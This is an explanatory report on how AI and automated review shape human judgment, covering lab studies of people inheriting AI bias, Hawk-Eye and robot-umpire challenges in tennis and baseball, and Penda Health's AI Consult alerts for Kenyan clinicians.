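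Participants changed about 33 percent of their answers when the AI disagreed. In a separate test with no second opinion, people changed only about 4 percent, so the AI caused most of the revisions. Participants' first answers also shifted toward "sad". They called 49.9 percent of the sets sad before using the AI and an average of 56.3 percent while using it, an increase of 0.84 standard deviations. By the last block of trials, the figure had reached 61.4 percent.

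Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's showed no detectable drift. Those answers were less biased than the AI's, which could explain the difference, so the researchers also swapped the labels. People who saw the AI's answers but thought they came from a person drifted to 55.3 percent by the last block, and those who saw human answers but thought they came from an AI drifted to 54.6 percent. Both the AI's stronger bias and people's belief that the answers came from an AI seem to have contributed.

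A second experiment ruled out copying more strictly. Participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, then chose how much weight to give the AI in a joint answer. They saw the AI's estimate only afterwards, so it could affect only later cases. One AI's estimates were about 25 points too high on average. Over 30 trials with it, participants' own estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased AI for five blocks. Their bias averaged 5 points and grew over time.

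Working with an accurate AI instead improved participants' judgments. Their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, and it was also lower than when they worked with an AI whose errors were random. Participants thought the biased AI had influenced them less than the accurate one, but Glickman and Sharot found that both had influenced them about equally. The biased AI made participants' estimates more biased, but their average error was no higher than before they used it.

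### Errors that continue after the AI is gone

Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the drift lasts. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, continued to measure participants' judgments after removing the AI's advice. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy according to which of two cell colours was more common. A simulated AI gave the right answer on most images but was always wrong about one type, in which 40 percent of the cells were dark and 60 percent light. The advice appeared with the image, whereas an AI review would come after the person's judgment.

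Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, repeated the test with 243 new participants, including a group that never had AI advice. They also warned some participants that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives error rates on the type of image that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | With the AI | After the AI was off | People who had not used the AI |
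|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, third experiment, warning | 32% | 15% | 6% |

The participants seem to have learned something like a rule from the AI. In the second 2023 experiment, they also saw five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for people who had not. Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent this. In the third 2023 experiment, about 81 percent of participants said they had spotted errors in its advice.

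Practice without the AI did not protect people from its biased advice either. One group in that experiment first classified 40 images alone and misclassified 7 percent of the critical type. Once the biased advice appeared, the group misclassified 37 percent of that type.

The evidence for the warning is weaker than the title of the 2026 paper suggests. Once the AI was off, only the AI users who had not seen the warning differed significantly from people who had never used the AI. But the direct test of the warning is to compare the two groups that had used the AI, and they did not differ significantly from each other. An earlier experiment in the same paper found a significant benefit across all its stages, so a warning probably helps somewhat.

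The 2023 paper describes the influence as long-term, but participants classified the 25 or 40 unassisted images immediately after the assisted ones. The 2026 sessions took about 13 minutes in total. These experiments show that the errors persist for minutes after the advice stops, but they did not test whether the errors last until the next day.

### Telling learning from absorbed error

People agree more with an AI both when they learn from a good one and when they absorb a bad one's errors, so researchers need to examine people's judgments on the cases the AI gets wrong. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which medical trainees worked with a biased AI and then alone. When working alone, the trainees made errors 26 percent of the time on the type of case the AI had got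 wrong, compared with 1 percent for trainees who had never used it. On the other cases, they made almost no errors, compared with about 2 percent for the trainees who had never used the AI.

Using the AI therefore came with a gain of 2 points on some cases and a loss of 25 on others. If those differences held in general, the trainees would be less accurate overall whenever more than about 7 percent (2 / 27) of their later cases were of the type the AI got wrong. The task was so easy that the trainees had almost no room to improve. In a harder task, people might learn enough from an AI to outweigh a few errors they picked up from it.

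Even a test with known answers can mislead if all the answers are the same. In an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, medical students practised diagnosis with an AI and then worked alone. One group found out after each practice case whether they and the AI were right. That group later correctly diagnosed 56 percent of the cases with a hidden sign of disease, compared with 48 and 46 percent in the other two groups that had used the AI. Cabitza and Vicente concluded that the students had learned to recognise the sign. But as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out, the correct answer in all those cases was "positive", so students could have scored higher by just saying "positive" more often. The same group did worse on the cases without the hidden sign, and overall accuracy was about the same in all three groups.

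The forensic research's measures of sensitivity and criterion can separate these explanations. Suppose someone recognises 70 of 100 positive cases and wrongly calls 30 of 100 negative cases positive. After some months of AI review, they recognise 80 of 100 positive cases. If their false alarms have fallen to 20, their sensitivity (d′) has risen from about 1.0 to 1.7 and they have learned something. If their false alarms have risen to 42, d′ is still about 1.0 and only their criterion has moved. They would score 80 percent either way on a test with only positive cases.

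A useful test would include positive and negative cases with known answers, some that the AI gets right and some that it gets wrong. People whose earlier work the AI had reviewed would judge these cases without AI, as would a comparison group that had done the same earlier work without review. If the reviewed group had absorbed the AI's errors, they would make those errors more often than the comparison group. Results need to be reported separately for each type of case. Counting how often the AI flags people's judgments is a poor substitute, since people can learn to avoid flags without judging any better, as some clinicians have done with AI alerts.

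Good results while the AI is available are not evidence of learning either. Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school mathematics classes one of two AI assistants for practice problems. Minutes later, all the students took an exam without AI. Both assistants had raised practice scores considerably, but on the exam, students who had used a version designed as a tutor did no better than those who had practised without AI, and students who had used the ordinary version did slightly worse. That drop is now less certain, because Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data with methods suited to the small number of classrooms, and its p-value rose from 0.02 to about 0.11.

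### How far the results apply to working professionals

An eyewitness usually makes one identification and has no notes to consult, while the judges or examiners whose decisions an AI would review make many decisions and write down their reasons. Those notes should make it harder to misremember how clear a case was. A witness also has good reason to think that a police officer knows who the suspect is, but judges and examiners may be less likely to believe that software knows the right answer.

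Most of the AI experiments tested students or people recruited online on tasks they had learned a few minutes earlier. Experts have more knowledge with which to judge an AI's answers, but that may not be enough to protect them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. An observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues found that after doctors had used AI routinely, they detected fewer growths without it than before. The AI had helped them during examinations, so the decline may have come from lack of practice rather than from anything the AI taught them.

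Some effects of AI do last. In an experiment by Corbett and Tangen, 375 people with strong misconceptions about psychology either talked with an AI that argued against their belief, read a textbook correction, or had a neutral conversation with an AI. Two months later, the first two groups still held the misconceptions less strongly than the third. But a conversation designed to change one belief is much more persuasive than a brief flag. Baseball umpires' adjustments after an overturned call did not consistently last into the next game.

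Staff under a permanent AI review would see its output for months, so a bias would have far more time to build up than in a 13-minute session. They might also find out from appeals or later events that the AI had been wrong. Such feedback weakened the AI's influence in the experiment by Li and colleagues, but participants got it within seconds of every answer. A disability judge may wait a year for the result of an appeal and never hear about most unchallenged decisions.

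## Tennis and baseball officials under automated review

Umpires in tennis and baseball can learn within seconds that their call differs from a machine's, and the machine's is nearly always right, so researchers can use it to check thousands of real calls. In both sports, how readily umpires called "in" or "strike" changed once players could ask for a review. Their ability to tell in from out, or strikes from balls, on close calls either stayed about the same or kept improving at its earlier pace.

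### How tennis umpires' calls changed

In a professional tennis match, up to ten umpires judge whether each ball lands in or out. Under Hawk-Eye review, players had two or three challenges per set and kept any that succeeded. The system used six to ten cameras to estimate where the ball had landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm.

Almog and colleagues compared 109 men's singles matches at seven tournaments without review to 589 matches at 28 tournaments with it. They first had to reconstruct the umpires' original calls, because once players could challenge, the data showed the result after any correction. They matched the Hawk-Eye data to lists of challenges and inferred other mistakes from how play continued. For instance, if a player hit the ball out and still won the point, the umpires had probably called it in. Video of 43 matches confirmed between 86 and 98 percent of these inferences,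 depending on the rule used.

Before review, tennis umpires misjudged 0.6 percent of all bounces, but 13.9 percent of those within 100 mm of the line and 32.9 percent of those within 20 mm. After review began, mistakes within 100 mm fell by 8 percent, though that estimate is uncertain, and mistakes on balls that landed just out rose by 34 percent. Mistakes fell by 4.1 percentage points on balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line and by 7.7 points on those 20 to 40 mm inside.

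The published rates are detailed enough to estimate sensitivity and criterion for the closest balls. Some figures in this table come from the study, and the rest are calculated from those.

| Balls within 20 mm of the line | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Landed out, but umpires called them in | 25% | 34% |
| Landed in, but umpires called them out | 41% | 36% |
| All wrong calls | 33% | 35% |
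| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Criterion (c; above zero means a lean towards "out") | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Before review, umpires leaned towards "out". Almog and colleagues cite a study of Wimbledon in 2007 that found the same lean, which may come from a visual illusion in which a moving object seems further along its path than it is. With review, the lean almost disappeared, but umpires made no fewer mistakes on these balls because they were no better at seeing where the balls landed. Their sensitivity fell slightly, which could easily be chance, since the matches without review contained only 556 such balls. Almog and colleagues also plotted the share of "in" calls against distance from the line, and the curves for the two periods were about equally steep.

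### Why umpires called more balls in

A short calculation shows how the threat of review can move an umpire's threshold. Suppose an umpire thinks that a ball has a chance p of having landed in. Let C1 be the cost to the umpire of wrongly calling a ball in, and C2 the cost of wrongly calling it out. Then

- the expected cost of calling "in" is (1 − p) × C1
- the expected cost of calling "out" is p × C2

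An umpire who wants to keep the expected cost low should call "in" when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2, which is the same as

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If an umpire cares equally about both mistakes, the threshold is 0.50. Almog and colleagues estimate that review made umpires care 37 percent more about wrong "out" calls, which stop a rally that can't be resumed. With C1 = 1 and C2 = 1.37, the threshold falls to 1 / 2.37, or 0.42. An umpire who gives a ball a 45 percent chance of being in would have called it out before review was introduced, and would now call it in.

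The threshold probably moved less than that. In the full model, the 37 percent applies only to wrong "out" calls that a player challenges, and players challenged about 45 percent of all wrong "out" calls. An umpire can't know beforehand which calls players will challenge, so the extra penalty is averaged over all wrong "out" calls. That average is about 17 percent, which puts the threshold at 0.46.

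The formula depends only on how much umpires minded wrong "out" calls relative to wrong "in" calls, so it can't explain why that ratio changed. Umpires may have dreaded the arguments that follow a wrong "out" call, or they may have relaxed about wrong "in" calls because Hawk-Eye could correct them. If they had mainly relaxed, they should have made more careless mistakes on balls further from the line. But on balls 20 to 100 mm away, the error rate fell by roughly two percentage points, both on serves and on other shots, so umpires seem to have become more attentive.

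Extra attention didn't help on the closest serves, where mistakes rose by 7.3 points. A plausible reason, given in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024), is that umpires already watched the lines very closely on serves and had little attention left to add.

The study has no good comparison group. Clay-court tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye review, but the ball leaves a mark on clay that umpires can inspect, so umpires there already had a different reason to favour "in". Something else that changed in tennis around 2006 could therefore have affected the results. This is less likely because calls got worse just outside the line while improving just inside it, which a general improvement in umpiring would not have caused. The pool of umpires and their training also stayed much the same, and an official who helped introduce the system confirmed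 that nobody had told umpires to call more close balls in.

The shift was clearest in the early rounds. From the quarter-finals on, when tournaments can pick their better umpires, it was smaller and not statistically significant. Higher stakes don't seem to be the reason, since the data showed no similar difference between the most prestigious tournaments and lesser ones. Less skilled umpires may have more doubtful calls, where a small change in threshold can matter.

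Players and spectators still got more accurate final decisions on balls that landed barely out, even though the umpires' first calls on those balls became less accurate. Players challenged about 42 percent of wrong "in" calls. If they did so just as often on the closest balls, about 20 percent of the balls that landed barely out would have ended up with a wrong "in" call, compared with 25 percent before review. The umpires' lower accuracy would matter if a tournament ever switched the review off.

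### Baseball's moving strike zone

When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the home-plate umpire decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate. If it did, the pitch is a strike, and otherwise it is a "ball". Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base.

Major League Baseball began testing automated calls in 2019. In the system it adopted for 2026, the umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call immediately by tapping their helmet. The stadium screen shows where the pitch went, and the system's ruling is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. *Inside Baseball* (2026) reports that 47 percent of fans preferred challenges, 30 percent preferred human umpires alone, and 23 percent wanted full automation.

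Lee and colleagues studied 4,114,256 called pitches from 2015 to August 24, 2026. By that date players had made 8,447 challenges, about four per game, and 53.6 percent had succeeded. *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) gives a success rate of 54 percent for the whole regular season. Umpires are far more accurate than these rates suggest, because players challenged only calls they doubted and used about 5 percent of their opportunities to challenge.

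To separate criterion from sensitivity, Lee and colleagues modelled the chance that an umpire would call a strike near each edge of the zone:

chance of a strike call = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

Here d is how far inside the edge the pitch passed, in inches, with negative numbers for pitches outside. The value α is how far outside the official edge the umpire's own boundary lies. If α is 1, the umpire calls strikes half the time on pitches an inch outside the official edge. The value σ measures how blurred the umpire's boundary is. The chance of a strike call rises from 27 percent σ inches outside that boundary to 73 percent σ inches inside it. A change in α is a change in criterion, and a smaller σ means greater sensitivity.

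Umpires had been changing for years, so a comparison with 2025 alone could mislead. Lee and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 11 seasons before challenges and extended it to 2026. The umpires' boundary was significantly further in than the line predicted, for the zone as a whole and at every edge except the top. Its sharpness was close to the prediction at all four edges. On fastballs, σ was 0.82 inches in 2026, compared with an average of 1.00 in earlier seasons, but that improvement fits the earlier trend.

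The change shows up in the kinds of mistake umpires made. This table covers pitches near the edges for four types of pitch.

| Type of pitch | Outside the zone, called a strike: 2015–25 | 2026 | Inside the zone, called a ball: 2015–25 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Slider | 45.1% | 27.8% | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| Curveball | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
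| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

Umpires called far fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone, and on changeups they also missed more real strikes. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the 2026 zone, so many of the "mistakes" from before 2026 were calls that didn't fit a standard the league had not yet adopted.

Umpires used to give established star batters a smaller strike zone than other batters, and that gap also narrowed in 2026. But they still called a wider zone with three balls and no strikes than with no balls and two strikes. Players could challenge calls in either situation, so the threat of review evidently didn't remove every habit it could have exposed.

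### What else changed in baseball

The league redefined the strike zone in the same season it introduced challenges. The new zone is a flat rectangle 17 inches wide that runs from 27 percent to 53.5 percent of the batter's height. The old rulebook described a three-dimensional space that depended on how the batter stood. The statistical model adjusts for the difference, but Lee and colleagues caution that the new zone, the challenges or both could have changed umpires' calls. All umpires came under the new system at once, so there was no comparison group.

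Major League Baseball grades umpires' calls after each game and allows some leeway at the edges of the strike zone. In 2025, a new labour agreement cut that leeway from two inches to three-quarters of an inch without changing the official zone, according to FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 2*. CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires* reported that umpires called fewer strikes at the edges in the first month of that season. They had therefore started to tighten the zone a year before any player could challenge a call.

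A straight line fitted to 11 seasons gives little weight to a sudden change in the last one, so the prediction for 2026 may have been too wide. Some of the apparent effect of challenges may instead be a continued response to the stricter grading. It is safer to conclude that umpires moved towards the standard the league judged them by than to credit challenges with the whole shift.

### After an overturned call

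Early in the 2026 season, NBC Sports' *Players say MLB's robot umpires are shrinking the strike zone* reported that some players thought instant feedback was shrinking the zone. Lee and colleagues' comparison of overturned and upheld calls, mentioned earlier, tests whether single corrections had such an effect.

When the system changed a call from ball to strike, the umpire's strike zone expanded at that edge for the rest of the game (p = 0.014). When it changed a strike to a ball, the zone tended to shrink there, but that result could be due to chance (p = 0.145). Neither correction had a detectable effect at the start of the umpire's next game, before the system had overturned another call. The estimates were imprecise, so a small lasting effect remains possible.

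Even the effect within a game is less certain than it looks, because challenged calls are not a random sample. An umpire whose strike zone has been too small for a few innings is more likely to have a ball call overturned. If the zone then returns to normal on its own, the data will show it expanding after the overturned call, even though the correction didn't cause the change. Upheld calls are an imperfect comparison, because an umpire whose call was upheld was probably not having the same lapse.

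If corrections do fade by the next game, they can't easily explain a shift that appeared across the whole season. Fielding teams also challenged more often than batting teams. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, the fielding team challenged between 31 and 65 percent of the time and the batting team between 19 and 30 percent. Fielding teams want strikes, so an umpire was more likely to be corrected for missing a strike than for calling a ball a strike. If anything, such corrections would tend to widen an umpire's zone, yet the zone shrank. Anticipation, the new definition and the stricter grading seem better explanations.

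Umpires receive the system's ruling only about four times a game, whereas participants in the laboratory studies of lasting AI bias saw the AI's answer on every case for part of the session. This difference may help explain why the effect of the corrections faded.

### Earlier monitoring that changed no calls

Baseball monitored its umpires electronically for 25 years before it let a machine overrule their calls. A camera system named QuesTec arrived in a few ballparks in 2001 and later covered 13. After a game, the league sent the umpire a disc showing the location of each pitch and the call. Umpires could easily avoid this feedback. Mills (2017) recounts in *Umpire Analytics* that some never received their discs, and one said he threw his straight in the trash. The league used the scores to assess umpires but agreed not to hire or fire anyone on that basis alone.

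The rate of called strikes rose by 5 percent between 2000 and 2002. QuesTec may have contributed, but the league was also pressing umpires to call a more uniform strike zone, and had gained more control over them after their failed mass resignation in 1999. ESPN had also begun to draw the strike zone on viewers' screens, which exposed umpires to public criticism.

Bradbury (2019), in *Monitoring and Employee Shirking*, compared ballparks with and without QuesTec cameras to separate the system's effect from changes that affected every park. Monitoring brought umpires' calls somewhat closer to what the league wanted. But umpires also responded strongly to the league's instructions in parks without cameras, so ordinary supervision must have caused much of the change. The comparison may understate QuesTec's effect, since an umpire who adjusts to the cameras in one park could keep calling the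 same zone in parks without them.

Monitoring may also have reduced discrimination. In *Strike Three*, Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011) found that umpires called fewer strikes for pitchers whose race or ethnicity differed from their own, mainly where umpires faced little scrutiny. Scrutiny was higher in parks with QuesTec, among other settings. *Racial Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* re-examines the question and reports that the results can change with the data set, the period, the statistical model and how researchers classify race. The finding is therefore a reason to look for similar effects elsewhere, but only weak evidence that they exist.

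In 2009 Major League Baseball replaced QuesTec with a system that gave umpires a detailed online report after every game. Measured against a fixed strike zone, umpires' accuracy rose from 85.4 percent in 2008 to 89.0 percent in 2014. Mills (2017), in *Technological innovations in monitoring and evaluation*, found that the improvements coincided with the changes in monitoring and the later changes in training and feedback. Younger umpires gained more from the training and immediate feedback.

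It isn't clear why younger umpires gained more. They may have better eyesight, and many were competing for permanent contracts. Umpires in general had little reward for accuracy, because how well they called balls and strikes had little to do with who worked postseason games. Mills suggests that professional pride may explain part of the improvement.

How umpires improved depended on what they had been getting wrong. Up to 2015, most of the gain came from low strikes that umpires had been calling balls. In 2015 they correctly called 87.8 percent of true strikes, up from 78.7 percent, while their accuracy on true balls rose by only about two points. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* reports that under the stricter grading of 2025, umpires instead called more balls and missed more strikes, while overall accuracy rose only very slightly.

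The 2025 season is the most useful comparison for anyone planning a nonbinding review. The league reversed no calls because of its grades, players could not challenge calls during the regular season, and the official zone stayed the same. Umpires' calls at the edges of the zone still changed within a month of the new grading. There was again no comparison group, but the speed of the change makes a gradual trend an unlikely explanation.

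### When a review can only advise

Baseball's experience suggests that a review can influence officials' decisions without the power to overturn them. But umpires knew that their employer kept their grades. Neither sport tested a review that gave officials private advice and promised never to use it against them. The evidence from sport therefore applies best to advisory reviews whose results reach the reviewed person's manager.

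The threshold calculation should also apply to any review that makes one kind of mistake feel worse than the other. Suppose a benefits agency runs its software only on claims that staff have approved. Staff may then have to explain wrong approvals, but the software never checks their refusals. If this makes a wrong approval feel 37 percent worse than a wrong refusal, someone who used to approve claims that were more likely valid than not would now want to be 58 percent sure (1.37 / 2.37). Almog gave Kellogg Insight the similar example of a judge who might release fewer people if an algorithm could overrule decisions to free dangerous defendants.

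The size of the effect in tennis is a poor guide to what an office should expect. A tennis umpire's mistake becomes public at once, and an angry player may be standing nearby. A flag that only the decision-maker sees is much less embarrassing, so the effect in an office could be smaller. It could also be larger, because tennis umpires could shift only the calls they were unsure of, and staff who judge disability or credibility may be unsure much more often.

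Umpires also had little hope of defending a call against such accurate machines, whereas a doctor or claims officer can often argue that the software is wrong about the case. People who expect to win that argument have less reason to change their first judgment, though some may still avoid a decision they would have to explain at length.

Because the machines were so accurate, these studies can't show how officials would adapt to a reviewer that is often wrong. They might start making the same mistakes as the reviewer, as participants in some of the laboratory studies did.

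Making corrections private would remove the embarrassment, but it could also make people less careful. Almog and colleagues cite evidence that inexperienced soccer referees treat real-time feedback as a safety net and put less effort into their first decisions. In tennis, officials' wish to avoid public correction seems to have outweighed this temptation. Private review would weaken that wish, so staff who trust the software to catch their mistakes might check their own work less carefully, even if they are free to reject its answer.

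## Clinicians whose notes an AI checks

An AI checker's advice to a clinician is private and can be wrong, unlike the rulings in tennis and baseball. The best field evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Two studies there compared clinicians who could see alerts from a checker named AI Consult with clinicians who could not. Other doctors gave higher ratings to the notes of clinicians who saw the alerts, and in the earlier study those clinicians also began to set off fewer alerts in the first place. Neither study found a significant improvement in patients' health.

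### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice but is not a doctor. The officer types the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines into separate fields of an electronic record. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain that the record system calls a language model, GPT-4o, whenever the officer finishes typing and leaves one of these fields. The model receives everything in the record up to that point and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

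- Green means no concern, and appears as a check mark.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical concern, and appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

After closing a red pop-up, the officer can change the entry or leave it alone. A change triggers another check, which may come back green. The review is advisory, although the pop-up makes a red alert much harder to overlook than a yellow one.

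OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who had diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis did not cover the anaemia, and the officer added it. A yellow alert can matter just as much. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a baby who seemed to have a cold. The baby's high heart rate triggered a yellow alert to check the heart. Njeri heard a murmur and referred the baby to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

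### A finished entry in an unfinished visit

AI Consult checks each entry after the officer completes it but before the visit ends. For example, the officer records a diagnosis before seeing any comment on it. The patient is usually still in the room, so the officer can ask another question or order another test.

Only the first entry of a visit fully counts as a judgment completed before AI review. By the time the officer enters a diagnosis, AI Consult may already have commented on the patient's history. An alert about a missing detail could lead to a better diagnosis even if the officer never revises one. This makes revision harder to separate from influence on later entries than in a laboratory study with one answer per case.

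### Checks that arrive too late

Penda chose this timing after trying a later one. In early tests, AI Consult ran only when the patient moved to another part of the clinic, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the next steps to the patient and was uncomfortable changing them.

The same problem recurred in another form once the tool was in use, because some officers were used to writing up visits afterwards. A patient might collect medicine before the officer had recorded the prescription and AI Consult had checked it. Penda coached these officers to write their notes during the visit, which Korom and colleagues describe as a major change in working habits for some, but essential if officers were to act on the alerts.

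A late check is therefore less likely to change the case it concerns, but it can still affect later ones. An officer who learns too late that a prescription was wrong may remember the alert when a similar patient comes in.

Changing a judgment is probably even harder when an AI reads a scan or tissue slide after a radiologist or pathologist has signed the report. The referring doctor may already have acted on the report, and colleagues can see any amended version. The imaging experiments described earlier therefore probably overstate how often specialists would amend a signed report. But a missed tumour is serious enough that many would accept the embarrassment of a correction, so specialists might amend reports much more often for major findings than for minor ones.

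### Alerts that half the officers never saw

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda showed the alerts to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. After some officers left the company, 57 remained in the group with alerts and 49 in the group without. For the group without alerts, AI Consult ran in shadow mode, logging the colours but not showing them to the officers.

Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579. The paper lists 20,589 visits in the group with alerts and OpenAI lists 20,859, so somebody probably swapped two digits.

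The shadow log shows how often red flags clear without anyone seeing them, for instance because the officer adds detail as the visit goes on.

Penda tracked the rates at which visits "started red" and were "left in red". A visit started red if AI Consult's first check of any category, such as the history or the treatment, came back red. It was left in red if the last check of any category was red.

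| | Officers who saw alerts | Officers in shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Started red, beginning of study | 45% | 45–50% |
| Started red, end of study | 35% | 45–50% |
| Left in red, beginning of study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, end of study | 20% | 40% |

By the end of the study, officers who saw alerts left half as many visits with a red rating as officers who didn't see them. Some of that gap arose because the officers who saw alerts revised their entries in response, but they had also begun to write different first entries, before AI Consult commented on them.

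The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed. In the shadow group, about 47 percent of visits started red and 40 percent ended red, so around one in six cleared up without the officer seeing an alert. If visits in the other group had cleared at the same rate, the share that were red would have fallen from 35 percent to about 30 percent, but it fell to 20. On this estimate, half of the final 20-point gap existed at the first check, and revision produced the other half. The split is approximate because the figures are rounded and a visit can start green and turn red later. A researcher who counted only the entries that officers changed after an alert would have missed a large part of the effect.

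The comparison may also understate the alerts' effect. Both groups worked in the same clinics, and one officer who got alerts said that better notes had a "ripple effect" on colleagues who didn't get alerts. The software also logged everyone's work, so any change caused by the logging itself would appear in both groups and cancel out.

Using shadow mode for a comparison group raises an ethical problem. In that group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after AI Consult had logged several red alerts that called for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The officer could not see the alerts. In the other group, an infant with low oxygen also died after red alerts, which the officer may or may not have seen. Penda did not know beforehand that the alerts would help, which is the usual justification for a comparison group. But an organisation that logs urgent warnings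 without showing them needs to decide in advance whether anyone will read them in time to act.

### Learning or avoiding the pop-up

The fall in visits that started red could reflect what officers had learned from earlier alerts, their expectation of a pop-up, or both. Penda could have separated the two effects by hiding the alerts again after April. Care taken to avoid a pop-up should then have faded, while habits learned from the alerts should have lasted for some time.

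An officer may also have had help from an alert about the history before the first check of the diagnosis. Korom and colleagues therefore looked at history checks alone and found a similar fall. For treatment, the share of visits that started red fell by 10 to 15 percentage points.

Officers can also avoid red alerts by writing more. Penda set up AI Consult to turn red when vital signs were missing, so an officer who measured a patient's temperature but didn't type it in would get an alert and learn to type it, improving the record without any change in judgment. At the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters for officers with alerts and 490 in the shadow group. But the gap was already about 100 characters at the start, so length alone doesn't easily explain a change that grew over the following weeks.

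Whether fewer red flags meant better care depends on how well the colours matched real errors. Physicians who did not know the colours rated a sample of the visits, with these results:

| Colour of the last check | Diagnosis had a significant error | Treatment had a significant error | Tests had a significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

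Red flags on diagnosis and treatment were informative but far from reliable. About a third of the treatments left in red had no significant error, and about a third of those left in green had one. For tests, the colour was almost useless as a sign of error, so officers who learned to avoid red flags there may have learned only what the software would flag.

The learning effect was also a surprise. Karan Singhal of OpenAI, who led the study, told TIME that "it wasn't what we set out to study". Researchers should retest a pattern they notice in data collected for another purpose before relying on it. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the shadow group's rate stayed flat over the same weeks.

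### Why visible alerts did little at first

During the first month, officers with alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than officers without them. Penda reviewed the alerts and judged them generally good, so poor advice was probably not the main reason the difference was so small.

Some officers may not have seen the alerts at all, so the result doesn't necessarily show that people ignore a review they are free to ignore. Penda's staff sat in on visits and found that responses were arriving late because so many officers were using the system at once. Early in that month, red alerts did not appear reliably, and the system did not yet record whether officers had acknowledged them. Some alerts also called for things that Penda's clinics don't do, such as taking a child's blood pressure. Engineers brought the average response time below three seconds, and Penda rewrote the instructions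 to the model.

From 1 March, Penda also began a campaign to get officers to respond to alerts. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached others one to one. Clinical leaders discussed real cases in which an officer had acted on a red alert. Each officer with alerts received their own left-in-red rate and was shown which tenth of officers they ranked in. Many were surprised by how they compared.

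The share of visits left in red then fell to 20 percent. The repairs, the coaching and the scores all reached the same officers within a few weeks, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The shadow group received neither alerts nor scores, so the study can't show whether scores would have worked without alerts. Baseball umpires changed their calls under stricter grading before players could challenge any, which suggests scores alone might have worked. To find out, Penda would have needed to give one group of officers only alerts, another both alerts and scores, and perhaps a third only scores, calculated from the shadow log.

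The scores also added an element of appraisal, in the sense used earlier, to the review. An officer could still dismiss any alert, but managers could see how often that happened and might send a coach. Penda presented the scores as encouragement, but not everyone responded. Among the officers who left the fewest visits in red, the share left in red fell from 20 percent to zero. Among those who left the most, the share rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these officers had lost interest.

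### Fewer errors in the notes

To learn whether the changes were improvements, Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians, who did not know about AI Consult, rate the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The table shows how much less common significant errors were among officers who saw alerts, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | First month | From 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
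| Tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

The alerts may have had some effect on history-taking and tests from the start, but they had no clear effect on diagnosis and treatment in the first month. The intervals for the two periods overlap in every row, so the evidence that the campaign reduced errors is weaker than the evidence that it reduced red flags.

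The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57 to 49 percent of visits after 1 March, and diagnostic errors from about 35 to 29 percent. These rates are very high even with the alerts, and they depend on the rater. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Ratings of the same visits by two newer OpenAI models mostly showed larger improvements than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because officers had learned to write notes that satisfied a similar model.

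Visits took longer with alerts, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without. About 4 percent of patients in each group said in a follow-up call that they were not feeling better, but around 60 percent of patients gave no answer.

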